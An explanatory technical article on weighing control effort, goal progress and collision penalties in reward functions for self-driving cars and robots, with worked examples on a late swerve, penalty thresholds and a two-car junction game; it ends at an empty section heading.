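# Control Effort, Goal Reaching and Collision Penalties in Multi-Agent Driving and Robot Control

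## Effort, goal and collision terms in a driving objective

Engineers who build a self-driving car or a mobile robot usually define a score and have a computer search for behaviour that scores well, rather than specify what the vehicle should do in every situation. The score usually combines progress towards a destination, the effort of steering, braking and accelerating, and a penalty for collisions. The relative size of these terms matters most when they conflict, which happens whenever another road user is in the way.

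Two cars approach a junction with no lights or signs, one heading north and the other east. Each is 30 metres from the point where their paths cross and travels at 10 metres per second, so if neither changes speed they collide in three seconds. Each car is an *agent*, something that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Here the observations are the positions and speeds of both cars, and the action is an acceleration. The agent's *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, that turns observations into actions. The *objective* is the number that rates a policy. Engineers call it a *reward* when higher is better and a *cost* when lower is better. The two are interchangeable because, as Murray (2010) points out in *Optimization-Based Control*, maximising a quantity is the same as minimising its negative. Reinforcement learning and optimal control both need an objective. In reinforcement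 learning, the policy improves by trial and error over many simulated runs, while in optimal control a computer works out the best actions from a model of the car.

When two cars each have their own objective, each car's score, and therefore its best action, depends on what the other does. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Liu, 2026) models a motorway merge this way, with nine vehicles that are each rewarded for staying near 15 metres per second, accelerating gently and keeping clear of the others.

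### The three terms

For the northbound car the objective, written as a cost, is

J = Σₜ (gₜ + r·uₜ² + cₜ)

The sum runs over the time steps of the drive. The goal term gₜ adds a penalty for every step before the car arrives or, when written as a reward, a bonus for progress. The control uₜ is the acceleration in metres per second squared, so uₜ² is in m²/s⁴, and the weight r converts it to the same points as the other terms. This middle term measures *control effort*, how hard the car uses its engine, brakes and steering. The collision penalty cₜ is zero on nearly every step and large on the step in which the car hits something. Many designers also discount later steps, multiplying each by a further factor just below one (0.99 for Yan and Liu), so that a distant crash counts less than an imminent one.

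Suppose each second of travel adds a penalty of one point, r is 0.1 and each step lasts a second. The northbound car can give way by braking at 2 m/s² for two seconds, holding 6 m/s until it reaches the crossing, and then regaining its speed at the same rate. It crosses about 1.3 seconds after the other car and loses about 1.7 seconds in all. Its effort is four steps at 2², or 16, which multiplied by r gives 1.6 points. Giving way therefore adds 3.3 points more than driving straight on, before any collision penalty. A certain crash scores better than giving way if the collision penalty is 3 points, but far worse if it is 100.

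### Where the effort term comes from

The squared control term is much older than learned driving. It belongs to linear-quadratic control, a branch of control theory that goes back to a paper Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. The method covers systems whose rate of change is a linear function of their state x and their control u. The designer picks the control that minimises

J = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

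where x lists the deviations from the desired state and u lists the control inputs. Q and R are weight matrices, tables of coefficients that in the simplest case hold one number for each squared deviation and one for each squared input. With a single input, R shrinks to the r of the driving objective.

A case with one variable shows what the weights do. Let x be the error in a car's speed and u its acceleration, so that the error changes at the rate u, and let the cost be qx² + ru². Murray's equations then reduce to a single line:

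u = −√(q/r)·x

If q and r are equal, a car that is 5 m/s too slow accelerates at 5 m/s². If r is a hundred times larger than q, the car accelerates at 0.5 m/s². If r is a hundred times smaller, the formula gives 50 m/s², about five times the acceleration of gravity and more than any ordinary car can achieve. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so doubling both changes nothing. With q fixed, the acceleration grows without limit as r approaches zero.

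The effort term was originally added because the problem has no usable answer without it. *Optimal Linear State Feedback Control Systems*, a chapter in Huibert Kwakernaak and Raphael Sivan's 1972 textbook, includes the input in the cost because minimising the error alone generally leads to indefinitely large inputs. A designer can cap the input instead, but the result may still be unpleasant. Murray works through the case where the input is capped and only the time taken counts. The best control is then "bang-bang", meaning that the input is always at one limit or the other. In a car, this would mean full throttle followed by full brake.

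Driving researchers tend to justify the effort term by comfort. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) classify penalties on acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) as comfort terms, and they criticise published rewards for neglecting fuel and other running costs. Yan and Liu connect comfort with energy use, introducing squared acceleration as a comfort term and then interpreting low average acceleration in their results as an energy saving. Smooth motion can also be an aim in itself. The reward for the racing agent GT Sophy, listed in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), has one penalty for the size of each steering change and another for many changes of direction in a short window. Gentler control should also reduce wear on brakes, tyres and steering motors, though Yan and Liu do not measure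 this.

The comfort mode in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) subtracts squared jerk, so it does not penalise steady hard braking once the braking has begun, whereas a penalty on squared acceleration applies for as long as the braking lasts. Both also penalise emergency stops. Abouelazm and colleagues raise this problem for two rewards that penalise hard braking, where the braking penalty may work against the safety term in the same sum.

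The guarantees of linear-quadratic control do not carry over to the driving objective. A quadratic cost has a single minimum at the desired state, and the controller moves towards it from any starting point. Adding a collision penalty for another car can create several local minima, such as passing ahead of that car or behind it. The penalised region also moves with the other car, whose policy the first car does not control.

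### Penalties at impact and penalties for closeness

A one-off collision penalty applies only when a crash happens. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025), for example, gives 25 points for arrival and subtracts 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or leaving the road. The simplest version penalises every crash equally, so a scrape in a car park counts as much as a collision at speed. The review by Abouelazm and colleagues describes one remedy, which multiplies the penalty by v² + 0.5, where v is the speed in metres per second. A crash at 10 m/s then receives a penalty about 22 times as large as a crash at 2 m/s.

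A one-off collision penalty scores a near miss the same as a wide berth, so a learning agent gets no warning before it collides. A distance-based penalty grows as the gap closes. *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos, 2019) uses one that equals 1 at the minimum safe distance and falls exponentially, to 0.37 one metre beyond that distance and 0.05 three metres beyond it. It covers only vehicles in the same lane, which suits the paper's straight freeway but would give the two cars at the junction no warning. For vehicles in different lanes, Yan and Liu penalise similar arrival times at the point where the paths meet, with the highest penalty when both vehicles are due at the same instant.

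Distance is a rough guide to danger, because two cars in a slow queue are close but safe. Abouelazm and colleagues prefer time to collision, the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing, and recommend combining a continuous term like this with a one-off penalty for impact. However, such a term also penalizes the car for some closeness that would never have led to a crash.

### Outcomes and shaping terms

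The designer wants the vehicle to arrive without crashing, but much of a typical published reward is there to help the policy learn. An untrained policy acts more or less at random, so it almost never reaches its destination and collects the reward for arriving. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that use the CARLA driving simulator and lists such sparse rewards among the field's persistent challenges. Designers usually respond with *reward shaping*, which adds small, frequent rewards that lead the policy towards the desired outcome.

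A shaping term that rewards progress along the route is safer than one that rewards distance travelled. Suppose the car gains a point for every metre by which it shortens its remaining route and loses a point for every metre by which it lengthens it. Driving 10 metres forward and 10 metres back then earns nothing, and the points for any completed trip add up to the length of the original route. Ignoring discounting, the term therefore cannot change which of two completed trips scores higher. If the car instead gains a point for every metre travelled in any direction, it can collect points by circling the block. Even with the progress term, a car that crashes four fifths of the way along the route keeps four fifths of the points.

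*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for simulated driving, trains two networks of the same design with different rewards. The simple version rewards reaching the goal and penalises collisions and leaving the road. The complex version adds terms for comfort, lane alignment, speed and more, most with small coefficients, such as 0.05 for comfort and 0.0038 for keeping to the centre of the lane. It also raises the collision coefficient from 0.5 to 3.0, so the added terms alone cannot explain any difference in how the two networks drive.

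### Exchange rates

Weights make it possible to add terms measured in seconds, metres, m²/s⁴ and crashes. In the junction example, one point per second together with r = 0.1 means that saving a second is worth 10 m²/s⁴ of summed squared acceleration. The weights imply this trade-off even if the designer never considered it. Leaving the weights out sets them all to one.

Control engineers have some methods for choosing the weights. Kwakernaak and Sivan suggest solving the problem for many values of the effort weight, plotting the remaining error against the effort spent, and choosing a point on the curve where the error is small enough and the inputs are not excessive. Bryson's rule, a common starting point, divides each squared quantity by the square of its largest acceptable value, which removes the units. Neither method carries over easily to collisions. The largest acceptable number of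 crashes is zero, so Bryson's rule would divide by zero. In practice, people set the weights by trial and error. Kwakernaak and Sivan leave the weights in their motor example to it, and Makantasis and colleagues used it 47 years later.

The reward used by Makantasis and colleagues subtracts 0.5 times the squared gap between actual and desired speed, 0.01 times the squared change of speed over each one-second step, and 20 points whenever the car is within the minimum safe distance of a vehicle ahead or behind in its lane, which they treat as a collision. The penalty is therefore 2 points for a second spent 2 m/s below the desired speed, 0.04 for slowing by 2 m/s in one second, and at least 21 for a second of collision, once the distance-based term is included. Before discounting, one second of collision weighs as much as about ten and a half seconds at 2 m/s below the desired speed. They gave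 collisions the heaviest weight because they wanted collision-free trajectories, but presumably did not choose this particular ratio deliberately.

A designer can combine the terms in ways other than adding them. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies progress by factors for lane position, speed, time to collision and comfort, then subtracts penalties for a few near-critical violations. Poor driving shrinks the reward for progress without turning it negative. The limits on the factors determine how much each one can matter. Comfort can fall no lower than 0.5, so a rough ride can at most halve the reward for progress, while the other factors can cut it to a tenth. Abouelazm and colleagues also discuss strict rankings, in which safety comes first and comfort matters only among the options that remain. A strict ranking needs no weights, but the published method they describe needs a hand-tuned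 threshold for each objective.

How much the exact weights matter varies between systems. *Driving is a Game* (2025) describes a planner that chooses a car's route while predicting how others will respond. It reports that changing the planner's reward weights had only a minor effect on performance on a hard planning benchmark. Removing whole terms reduced performance more, and removing the progress term reduced it most. Removing the collision terms did more harm on a second benchmark with more interaction between vehicles. The minor effect of changing the weights is decent evidence that some planners tolerate a range of weights, though it covers only the combinations tried in one system.

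### Unsafe and timid behaviour

*Unsafe* behaviour here means a collision or a breach of a safety condition the tester has set, such as a minimum distance. An objective can lead to it in two ways.

In a *goal-driven failure*, the goal term outweighs the collision penalty. Abouelazm and colleagues cite an example from W. Bradley Knox and colleagues in which a stationary obstacle blocks the road. A human driver would wait. An agent penalized for every moment without progress may score higher by driving into the obstacle, because the total penalty for a long wait exceeds the penalty for the crash. Each term measures what it should, but the terms are weighted incorrectly.

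A *proxy-driven failure* comes from measuring a *proxy*, a quantity that stands in for what the designer wants but may not match it. Speed and distance travelled are common proxies for progress, but Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a car can score well on either while driving away from its destination. The circling car is another example, and it is also unsafe if it circles against the flow of traffic. Reweighting speed against comfort does not fix a term that rewards the wrong thing.

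*Timid behaviour* is stopping, waiting or detouring where a competent driver would safely proceed. At the junction, the northbound car would stay at the line long after the eastbound car had gone. A weak goal term can cause this. Makantasis and colleagues warn that too small a weight on speed makes the car crawl or leaves it immobile. *DriveMind* (2025), which compares several driving rewards, reports that agents given penalties but no positive reward for driving settled at speeds close to zero, since a stationary car rarely collides with anything. An excessive penalty can have a similar effect even with a goal term. Another reward in the same comparison produced comfortable but often overly conservative driving, which *DriveMind* attributes to that reward's large safety penalties. Raising the collision penalty in response to crashes may therefore fix a goal-driven failure, leave a proxy-driven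 one unchanged, or make the car too timid to enter the junction.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Mathematical analysis can establish what the best possible policy does under given weights if the model is small enough to solve, but a trained network may fall well short of that optimum. Calculating the trade-offs in a published reward by hand, as above, needs no simulator and shows which outcomes score higher under the objective, but not whether training will find the policy that exploits those trade-offs.

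In a simulator, researchers can change one weight, hold everything else fixed, and count crashes and stalled cars at a scale that would be impossible on a road. The results also depend on the simulated traffic and the training method. Yan and Liu used the same reward to train two policies, one with all the vehicles learning together and the other with a single learner among rule-following cars. Among vehicles that followed the jointly trained policy, that policy averaged 0.5 m/s² of acceleration and the single-learner policy averaged 3.0 m/s². Control effort can therefore differ sixfold with no change to the objective.

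Trials on physical robots and vehicles add sensor noise, delays and people, but they are usually far fewer than simulated runs. Yan and Liu tested their jointly trained policy on recorded motorway traffic, where it completed 100 merges without a collision, and left tests on real vehicles to future work. Records from public roads are the most relevant evidence, but they are the hardest to connect to the weights because an outside observer sees how the car behaved and seldom knows its objective.

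## What a single vehicle does when effort is weighed against a collision

A car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when an obstacle appears in its lane. To miss it, the car must move d metres sideways within T seconds. The car starts with no sideways speed, and its final sideways speed is unconstrained. The obstacle stays still, so there is no second driver to predict. The objective has only two terms: the integral of squared sideways acceleration, with an effort weight of 1, and a fixed penalty if the car hits the obstacle.

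### A swerve with too little warning

Let a(t) be the sideways acceleration at time t. Whatever speed the car gains at that moment carries it sideways for the remaining T − t seconds, so the total displacement is

d = ∫₀ᵀ (T − t)·a(t) dt

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how cheaply the car can cover that distance. For any two functions, the square of the integral of their product is at most the product of the integrals of their squares. With T − t and a(t) as the two functions, this gives

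d² ≤ ∫₀ᵀ (T − t)² dt · ∫₀ᵀ a(t)² dt = (T³/3) · ∫₀ᵀ a(t)² dt

The effort is therefore at least 3d²/T³. The car achieves this minimum with a(t) = 3d(T − t)/T³, which starts at a peak of 3d/T² and falls steadily to zero. Steering early is efficient because the speed it produces moves the car for longer.

For a swerve of 2 metres and a collision penalty of 10, the numbers are:

| Warning time (s) | Least effort (points) | Peak acceleration (m/s²) | Lower-cost choice |
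|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | swerve |
| 1.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | swerve |
| 1.06 | 10 | 5.3 | about equal |
| 1.0 | 12 | 6.0 | crash |
| 0.9 | 16.5 | 7.4 | crash |

With less than about 1.06 seconds of warning, the optimal action is to drive straight into the obstacle without turning the wheel. A partial swerve would add effort and still incur the full penalty.

If the tyres can hold 8 m/s² sideways, the fastest possible swerve uses all of it throughout and takes √(2d/8), or 0.71 seconds. With between 0.71 and 1.06 seconds available, the car can avoid the crash, but doing so scores worse under the objective than crashing. At 20 m/s, this range covers obstacles that appear between 14 and 21 metres ahead. Braking at 8 m/s² would take 25 metres, so the car can avoid them only by steering.

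When the warning is short, the effort of swerving exceeds the collision penalty, because the effort grows with the inverse cube of the time available while the penalty stays the same. Halving the warning multiplies the effort by eight. If a tester always gives the car two seconds, the penalty is more than six times the effort, so the car swerves every time and the tester might conclude that the weights are safe. Raising the penalty from 10 to 12 lowers the break-even warning time only from 1.06 seconds to 1 second.

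The example leaves out the effort of straightening up, since at T = 1 the car still has a sideways speed of 3 m/s. If the car must end with no sideways speed, perhaps because of a barrier beside the lane, the least effort is 12d²/T³, four times as much. The break-even time rises to 1.69 seconds, and just below that time the car accepts a crash that it could have avoided with a peak acceleration of about 4.2 m/s².

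A large enough collision penalty solves the problem. The hardest swerve the tyres allow, 8 m/s² for 0.71 seconds, takes about 45 points of effort. With any penalty above that, the optimum is to swerve whenever possible.

### A penalty that keeps the learner parked

The penalty of 10 that is too small for the late swerve can also be too large. Suppose that arriving is worth 10 points, that driving costs 1 point of effort whether or not the car arrives, and that the car crashes with probability p. If the collision penalty is C, driving scores 10(1 − p) − 1 − pC on average. Staying parked scores zero, so parking wins once

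C > (10(1 − p) − 1)/p

A novice that crashes on half its trips scores higher by staying parked once the collision penalty exceeds 8. For a skilled driver that crashes on one trip in 20, that threshold is 170. With a penalty of 10, the novice averages −1 by driving and 0 by staying parked, so training pushes it towards parking. The skilled driver averages 8 by driving, and still accepts crashes that come with less than 1.06 seconds of warning.

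Solving for p instead of C gives the *indifference point*, the crash probability at which driving and staying parked score equally well. Here it is 9/(10 + C), or 45% for a penalty of 10. The same calculation works for any published reward that states its coefficients. With the penalty of just over 45 that enforces the late swerve, the indifference point drops to about 16%. The novice needs a penalty below 8, so no fixed penalty suits both drivers.

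The late crash is the best-scoring behaviour, so a better-trained policy will do it more reliably. Parking, by contrast, is the best choice only for a car that drives badly. The novice would score 8 if it became skilled, but it gets no practice while parked.

The same trap occurs when training walking robots. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), which trained controllers for a four-legged robot called ANYmal, reports that heavy penalties on motion at the start of training make standing still a local minimum, where every small change in behaviour scores worse. The training therefore starts with low penalties and raises them as the robot improves. In the parking example, this would mean keeping the penalty below 8 until the crash rate falls, then raising it past 45.

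A penalty at every time step also gets the vehicle moving. *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance* (2019) began with a reward under which a boat could score zero by staying still in a safe spot. It therefore subtracts a constant "living penalty" at each step, sized so that a boat in open water, aligned with its path, receives zero net reward at a tenth of its top speed.

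A time penalty like this can bring the crashes back. Suppose the car in the parking example loses half a point per second in runs of up to 60 seconds. Staying parked now scores −30, so even the novice drives. But, as in Knox's example of the blocked road, crashing at once now scores better than waiting more than 40 seconds and then arriving. *Imagined Potential Games* (2024), which trained simulated agents to pass each other in tight spaces, reports that when the collision penalty was too small, agents crashed to escape the negative rewards that built up as they backed out of a narrow hallway to let others through. When it was too large, they kept too far from obstacles. When the reward for approaching the goal was smaller than the energy penalty, they got stuck. The paper offers these as lessons from tuning and does not report crash counts for them. Its solution was to guarantee every surviving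 agent at least 0.01 points per step.

Ending the run on impact can make learning harder as well. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) trains a simulated robot arm to reach a target among pillars, with a constant penalty per step. In preliminary runs that ended on contact, the policy without the paper's additional safety term collapsed to a 100% collision rate. The researchers attribute this to a failure to learn, though an early crash also stops the per-step penalty, which may have contributed. They then let the arm pass through the pillars and subtracted 0.2 from the reward for every step inside one.

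### How large a penalty has to be

In optimisation theory, a *constraint* is a condition that the solution must satisfy, not a term that can be traded off against others. A *penalty method* drops the constraint and subtracts from the solution's score for violating it. The penalty is *exact* if the best solution to the new problem is also the best solution to the original one. For a constraint written as g ≤ 0, the standard exact penalty is κ·max(0, g), which grows in proportion to the violation.

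The weight κ has to exceed the constraint's *Lagrange multiplier*, the rate at which the best achievable cost rises as the constraint tightens. In the swerve, the constraint is to move at least d metres, the least effort is 3d²/T³, and the multiplier is the derivative of that effort with respect to d, or 6d/T³. At T = 1 and d = 2, each extra metre costs effort at a rate of 12 points. (This equals the total cost of the swerve only because d happens to be 2.)

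Suppose the objective penalises each metre by which the car falls short of clearing the obstacle, instead of applying a flat penalty for any contact. At 10 points per metre, the car moves 1.67 metres and clips the obstacle by 33 centimetres. Above 12 points per metre, it completes the swerve. Setting the per-metre penalty slightly too low therefore causes a slight collision, rather than eliminating the swerve entirely as a slightly low flat penalty did.

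Squaring the shortfall removes the threshold. With a weight of 10 on the squared shortfall, the car still overlaps the obstacle by 46 centimetres. The overlap falls to about 6 centimetres with a weight of 100 and about 6 millimetres with a weight of 1,000. It never reaches zero, because the penalty for the last millimetre is too small to justify the effort of removing it. *CSPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for constrained problems, states that a smooth penalty such as a square typically needs an infinite weight to match the constraint exactly, and that only certain penalties with a kink at the boundary can do so with a finite weight.

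Several papers apply the multiplier condition to control and reinforcement learning. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that the constrained and penalised versions of a policy update have the same solutions if κ is at least as large as the largest multiplier. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) makes a weaker claim for planned trajectories, that every solution of the constrained problem also solves the penalised one. The weaker claim is safer when κ exactly equals the multiplier, because the penalised problem can then have solutions that break the constraint. For example, when minimising −x subject to x ≤ 0, the multiplier is 1, and with κ = 1 every positive x scores as well as x = 0. A designer can avoid this by setting κ strictly above the multiplier.

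The theorem also has conditions that driving does not always meet. The version that Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025) prove in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* relies on the problem being convex, which roughly means that a blend of two acceptable solutions is also acceptable. This holds for the small policy update they consider but not for the choice of a route, since a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but the average of those two routes goes through the obstacle.

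A car must avoid the obstacle at every instant, so the multiplier is distributed over time and may be concentrated at a single moment. *Exact Penalty Functions for Optimal Control Problems II* (2019) proves that a finite weight is enough when, among other conditions, the multiplier has no such concentration. The swerve violates that condition because the only critical moment is when the car reaches the obstacle's corner. If the penalty is the depth of overlap added up over time, a car that arrives slightly short of clearing the corner while moving sideways at 3 m/s clears the obstacle almost at once. The penalty then shrinks with the square of the shortfall, so no finite weight removes the overlap entirely.

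A *barrier function* avoids the threshold by penalising the car before it reaches the boundary, with a penalty that rises without limit as the gap closes. This makes the car somewhat more cautious than the constraint requires. Milosevic and colleagues note that a fixed barrier changes which solution is best and can lower the reward.

A designer can know that a threshold exists without knowing its value. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) calls the largest multiplier intractable to estimate and uses a fixed weight of 5, which it found effective across its tasks. That is a reasonable starting value for problems with similar scaling, but there is no particular reason to use it for rewards scaled differently.

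### Penalties on failure itself

Most driving rewards use a flat collision penalty. The most relevant theory for these is in *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021), which shows that, under mild conditions, some finite penalty is enough to produce a controller that avoids failure whenever it can and otherwise performs as well as any safe controller. Any larger penalty also works.

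The argument depends on the *viability kernel*, the set of states from which the vehicle can avoid failure forever. A car 30 metres from a wall and closing at 20 m/s is inside the kernel because it can still stop. At 10 metres, it is outside the kernel if it can neither stop nor swerve in time, even if it hasn't hit anything yet. A penalty for hitting the wall lowers the value of every state outside the kernel, since all of them lead to a crash, but doesn't change the value of driving safely inside it. Once the best state outside is worth less than the worst state inside, an optimal controller never leaves the kernel.

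In continuous time, the penalty that guarantees this is

p* = (R·τ − V)·e^(F/τ) − R·τ

R is the highest reward per second available outside the kernel, V is the lowest value of any state inside it, F is the longest time a vehicle can postpone an unavoidable failure, and τ is the discounting time scale in seconds. A small τ means the objective gives little weight to the distant future.

Massiani and colleagues illustrate the formula with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses a point per second on the shelf until it reaches the far end, and perversely gains a point per second while falling. It drives at 0.2 shelf lengths per second, and τ is one second. If the fall takes one second, the robot stays on the shelf once the penalty for hitting the ground exceeds 4.4. That threshold rises to 39 for a three-second fall and 295 for a five-second fall, because a longer fall earns the robot more points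 and delays the penalty, so discounting shrinks it more.

Their satellite example is more directly relevant to control effort. A simulated satellite has to hold its orbit without crashing or drifting out of radio range. When it earns a reward only at the target orbit, any penalty above zero keeps it safe. Rewarding it for being near the target height, whatever its speed, raises the required penalty to 111, because it can then collect the reward on its way to a crash. Deducting reward for high speed and squared thrust instead raises the required penalty to 136, because the satellite then loses a lot of reward in some safe states. The rewards and speed deductions are only one point per step.

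In a driving objective, penalties on control effort and time create the need for a large collision penalty because they lower V, the value of the worst safe state. A speed bonus raises R if the car can still collect it on the way to an unavoidable crash. Adding either kind of term can make a safe reward unsafe, even if the collision penalty stays the same.

### Where the guarantee breaks down

The theory assumes that a safe action exists. Almubarak, Sadegh and Theodorou (2023), in *Barrier States Theory for Safety-Critical Multi-Objective Control*, call feasibility a "fundamental, yet obvious, assumption" of their method. A car 10 metres from an obstacle at 20 m/s would need 16 m/s² of steady sideways acceleration or 20 m/s² of braking to avoid it. If its tyres can provide only 8 m/s², it will crash whatever the penalty. A penalty scaled by impact speed would still give the car a reason to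 brake, but a flat penalty gives it little reason beyond the slight incentive to delay the crash when future penalties are discounted.

An optimal controller with full knowledge would never have entered that state, because it would have slowed down before passing the parked van that hid the obstacle. A real car may not detect that it has left the viability kernel until the obstacle comes into view, and by then the large penalty can no longer prevent the collision.

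Discounting is usually a smaller problem in driving than in the shelf case. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s stops within 2.5 seconds, so it cannot postpone an unavoidable crash much longer than that. With ten decisions a second, the exponential term raises the required penalty by about 30% at a discount factor of 0.99 and multiplies it by 14 at a factor of 0.9. A very long horizon can also raise the required penalty if safe driving carries a continuing cost, because crashing then avoids more future cost.

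The finite threshold also depends on there being a limit to how long a vehicle can put off an unavoidable failure. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that smooth mathematical models often have no such limit. In these models, a vehicle just outside the kernel may take arbitrarily long to fail, even though a real machine would fail much sooner.

Noise is a bigger problem than any of these. Larger penalties are harmless when perfect safety is possible, but on a real road it generally isn't. In the parking example, if one trip in 1,000 ends in a crash however well the car drives, a penalty above 8,990 keeps even the best possible driver parked. Massiani and colleagues studied deterministic systems, but they expect failure penalties to harm performance when disturbances rule out perfect safety.

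A designer might respond by allowing a small risk, but a single penalty often cannot produce that level of risk. In an example from the same paper, an agent can stay safe for no reward or take an action that earns 1 point and then leads to failure. The permitted risk allows it to take the action 10% of the time. The agent always takes the action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every frequency scores the same, so the agent has no reason to prefer the permitted 10%.

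Noise can also come from the policy itself. To encourage exploration, many training methods reward *entropy*, a measure of how random the policy's actions are. The weight on this reward is called the temperature. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) shows that no finite penalty is exact under this reward, because the policy gives every action some probability, including the fatal ones. If a fatal action is worth 10 points less than the only safe alternative, a policy with temperature 1 chooses it about once in 22,000 decisions, and one with temperature 5 chooses it 12% of the time. However, if the penalty is large enough, though still finite, the policy's most likely action is safe, and engineers often use only that action after training.

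Entropy also helps, because it steers the policy away from states with few safe actions. In one test, a simulated pendulum was rewarded for leaning towards a 40° angle that it could not hold, with a penalty of 90 for falling past 90°. Policies with higher temperatures stayed closer to upright and survived stronger disturbances over 100 test runs. The same effect can make a policy too cautious. A one-legged hopping robot, with a penalty of 500 for losing its balance, hopped more slowly at higher temperatures, and in some training runs it learned to stand still and collect the reward for staying upright.

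A trained network only approximates the optimum, and a change that lowers its estimate for a dangerous state also affects its estimates for similar safe ones. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety in that case. *CSPO* warns that large penalty weights make the training signal noisier and can produce overly cautious behaviour. Some training methods adjust the weight automatically, so nobody has to guess it. But if no violations are allowed, the weight can only rise, and Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) explain in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* that this destabilises training.

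In practice, the late swerve sets a lower limit on the penalty, while noise and the learner's own mistakes set an upper limit. The theory guarantees the lower limit in idealised conditions, but not that the upper limit is higher.

### Collision probability against travel time

When no route is perfectly safe, the designer has to decide how much performance to give up to lower the risk. Sarabu, Makkapati and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Optimal Control Under Parametric Uncertainties*, measured this trade-off for a simulated robot crossing a space with 2, 3, 5 or 10 moving obstacles. The robot had to travel 30 units as quickly as possible, with a top speed of 1. The obstacles moved at right angles to its route at a nominal speed of 0.25, but their true speeds were uncertain.

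The planner constrained each route to avoid collisions if the obstacles moved at their expected speeds. It also added a penalty for *sensitivity*, the amount by which the safety margin would change if an obstacle moved faster or slower than expected. A multiplier made this penalty highest near the obstacles and close to zero far away, where a change in the margin would not matter. The researchers planned routes with penalty weights of 0, 0.1, 0.33 and 1. They tested each route in 1,000 simulated runs with randomly altered obstacle speeds and counted the collisions.

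With two or three obstacles, the robot could cut its collision probability by 95% with a 10% longer trip. The fastest route passes so close to the obstacles that a small detour removes most of the risk. Safer routes took longer as the number of obstacles increased.

The test was harsh in some ways. The speed changes had a variance of 0.1, so their standard deviation was 0.32, which is larger than the nominal speed. In about a fifth of the draws, an obstacle would have moved backwards. The robot also followed its planned route blindly. A real car would see an obstacle speeding up and respond, so it might need less of a detour, and the 10% figure should not be applied to roads. The objective also included only time and sensitivity, not control effort.

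An ordinary collision penalty would produce the same detour only if a crash was likely enough to begin with. If each unit of time adds a one-point penalty, a 10% longer trip adds about 3 points. Removing 95% of a 20% crash risk outweighs those 3 points once the collision penalty exceeds about 16, but removing 95% of a 1% risk requires a penalty of about 316. A fixed collision penalty therefore justifies less additional caution as a car becomes safer, even when that caution would add only a few seconds.

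Sarabu and colleagues also found that the result depends on how the designer writes the constraint. In one test, a car had to cross a railway line ahead of or behind a train whose speed was uncertain. They first based the constraint on the straight-line distance between the car and the train. The car drove to its destination in minimum time and left no extra margin at the crossing, no matter how heavily they penalized sensitivity. When they rewrote the constraint so that the train's position counted only while the car was on the track, the car began to leave a safe gap. The train, like the obstacles in the other tests, kept to its course regardless of what the car did.

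## What changes when several vehicles avoid each other

Other drivers react to what a car does, and each has its own objective. Two cars can therefore crash or wait for each other indefinitely, even if each car's weights on control effort, goal reaching and collisions are sensible by themselves.

### The junction game

Two identical cars reach an unmarked junction at the same moment. Each must choose whether to advance or yield before it can see what the other does. A car that yields loses e points for the delay and the effort of braking and speeding up again. If both advance, they crash and each loses C points. A car that advances alone loses no points.

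If C is less than e, as with the 3-point collision penalty in the original junction example, each car scores better by advancing whatever the other does, so both advance and crash.

If C is greater than e, each car does best by doing the opposite of the other. Either the northbound car goes and the eastbound car yields, or the reverse. Both outcomes are *Nash equilibria*, meaning that neither car can lower its cost by changing only its own strategy. But nothing in the costs tells identical cars which of the two to pick. If they run the same policy and see the same situation, the best they can do is choose at random, each advancing with the same probability q. Advancing then costs qC on average and yielding costs e, and the two are equal when

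q = e/C

In the *mixed equilibrium*, each car advances with probability e/C. If one car advanced less often, the other would do better by always advancing, and if it advanced more often, the other would do better by always yielding. The cars crash with probability (e/C)² and both wait with probability (1 − e/C)².

| C/e | Each car advances | Both advance and crash | Both wait | One passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
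| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 81% | 18% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 1.98% |

Raising the collision penalty replaces crashes with standoffs. A tester who counted only collisions would see a large improvement, but each car's average loss is e in every row, the same as if it always yielded.

The table also makes the high penalties look safer than they are, since two waiting cars have to choose again. Suppose each further round of waiting costs another e, and let V be the average cost of the whole encounter. Advancing costs qC, while yielding costs e plus another V if the other car also yields, so

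V = qC = e + (1 − q)V

This gives q = √(e/C), which is higher than before because yielding no longer guarantees that the standoff ends. With C/e at 100, each car now advances 10% of the time in each round. The standoff lasts about five rounds on average and ends in a crash about 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% when there was only one round.

A priority rule prevents both crashes and standoffs without changing any weights. If vehicles give way to traffic from the right, the eastbound car yields and the northbound car goes. The eastbound car loses e by yielding, which is less than it would lose in a certain crash, and the northbound car would gain nothing by stopping. The average loss per car falls to e/2. A traffic light or a clear difference in arrival time also works, as long as both cars interpret it the same way. If each car estimates that the other arrived first, both wait.

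### Unequal weights and who gives way

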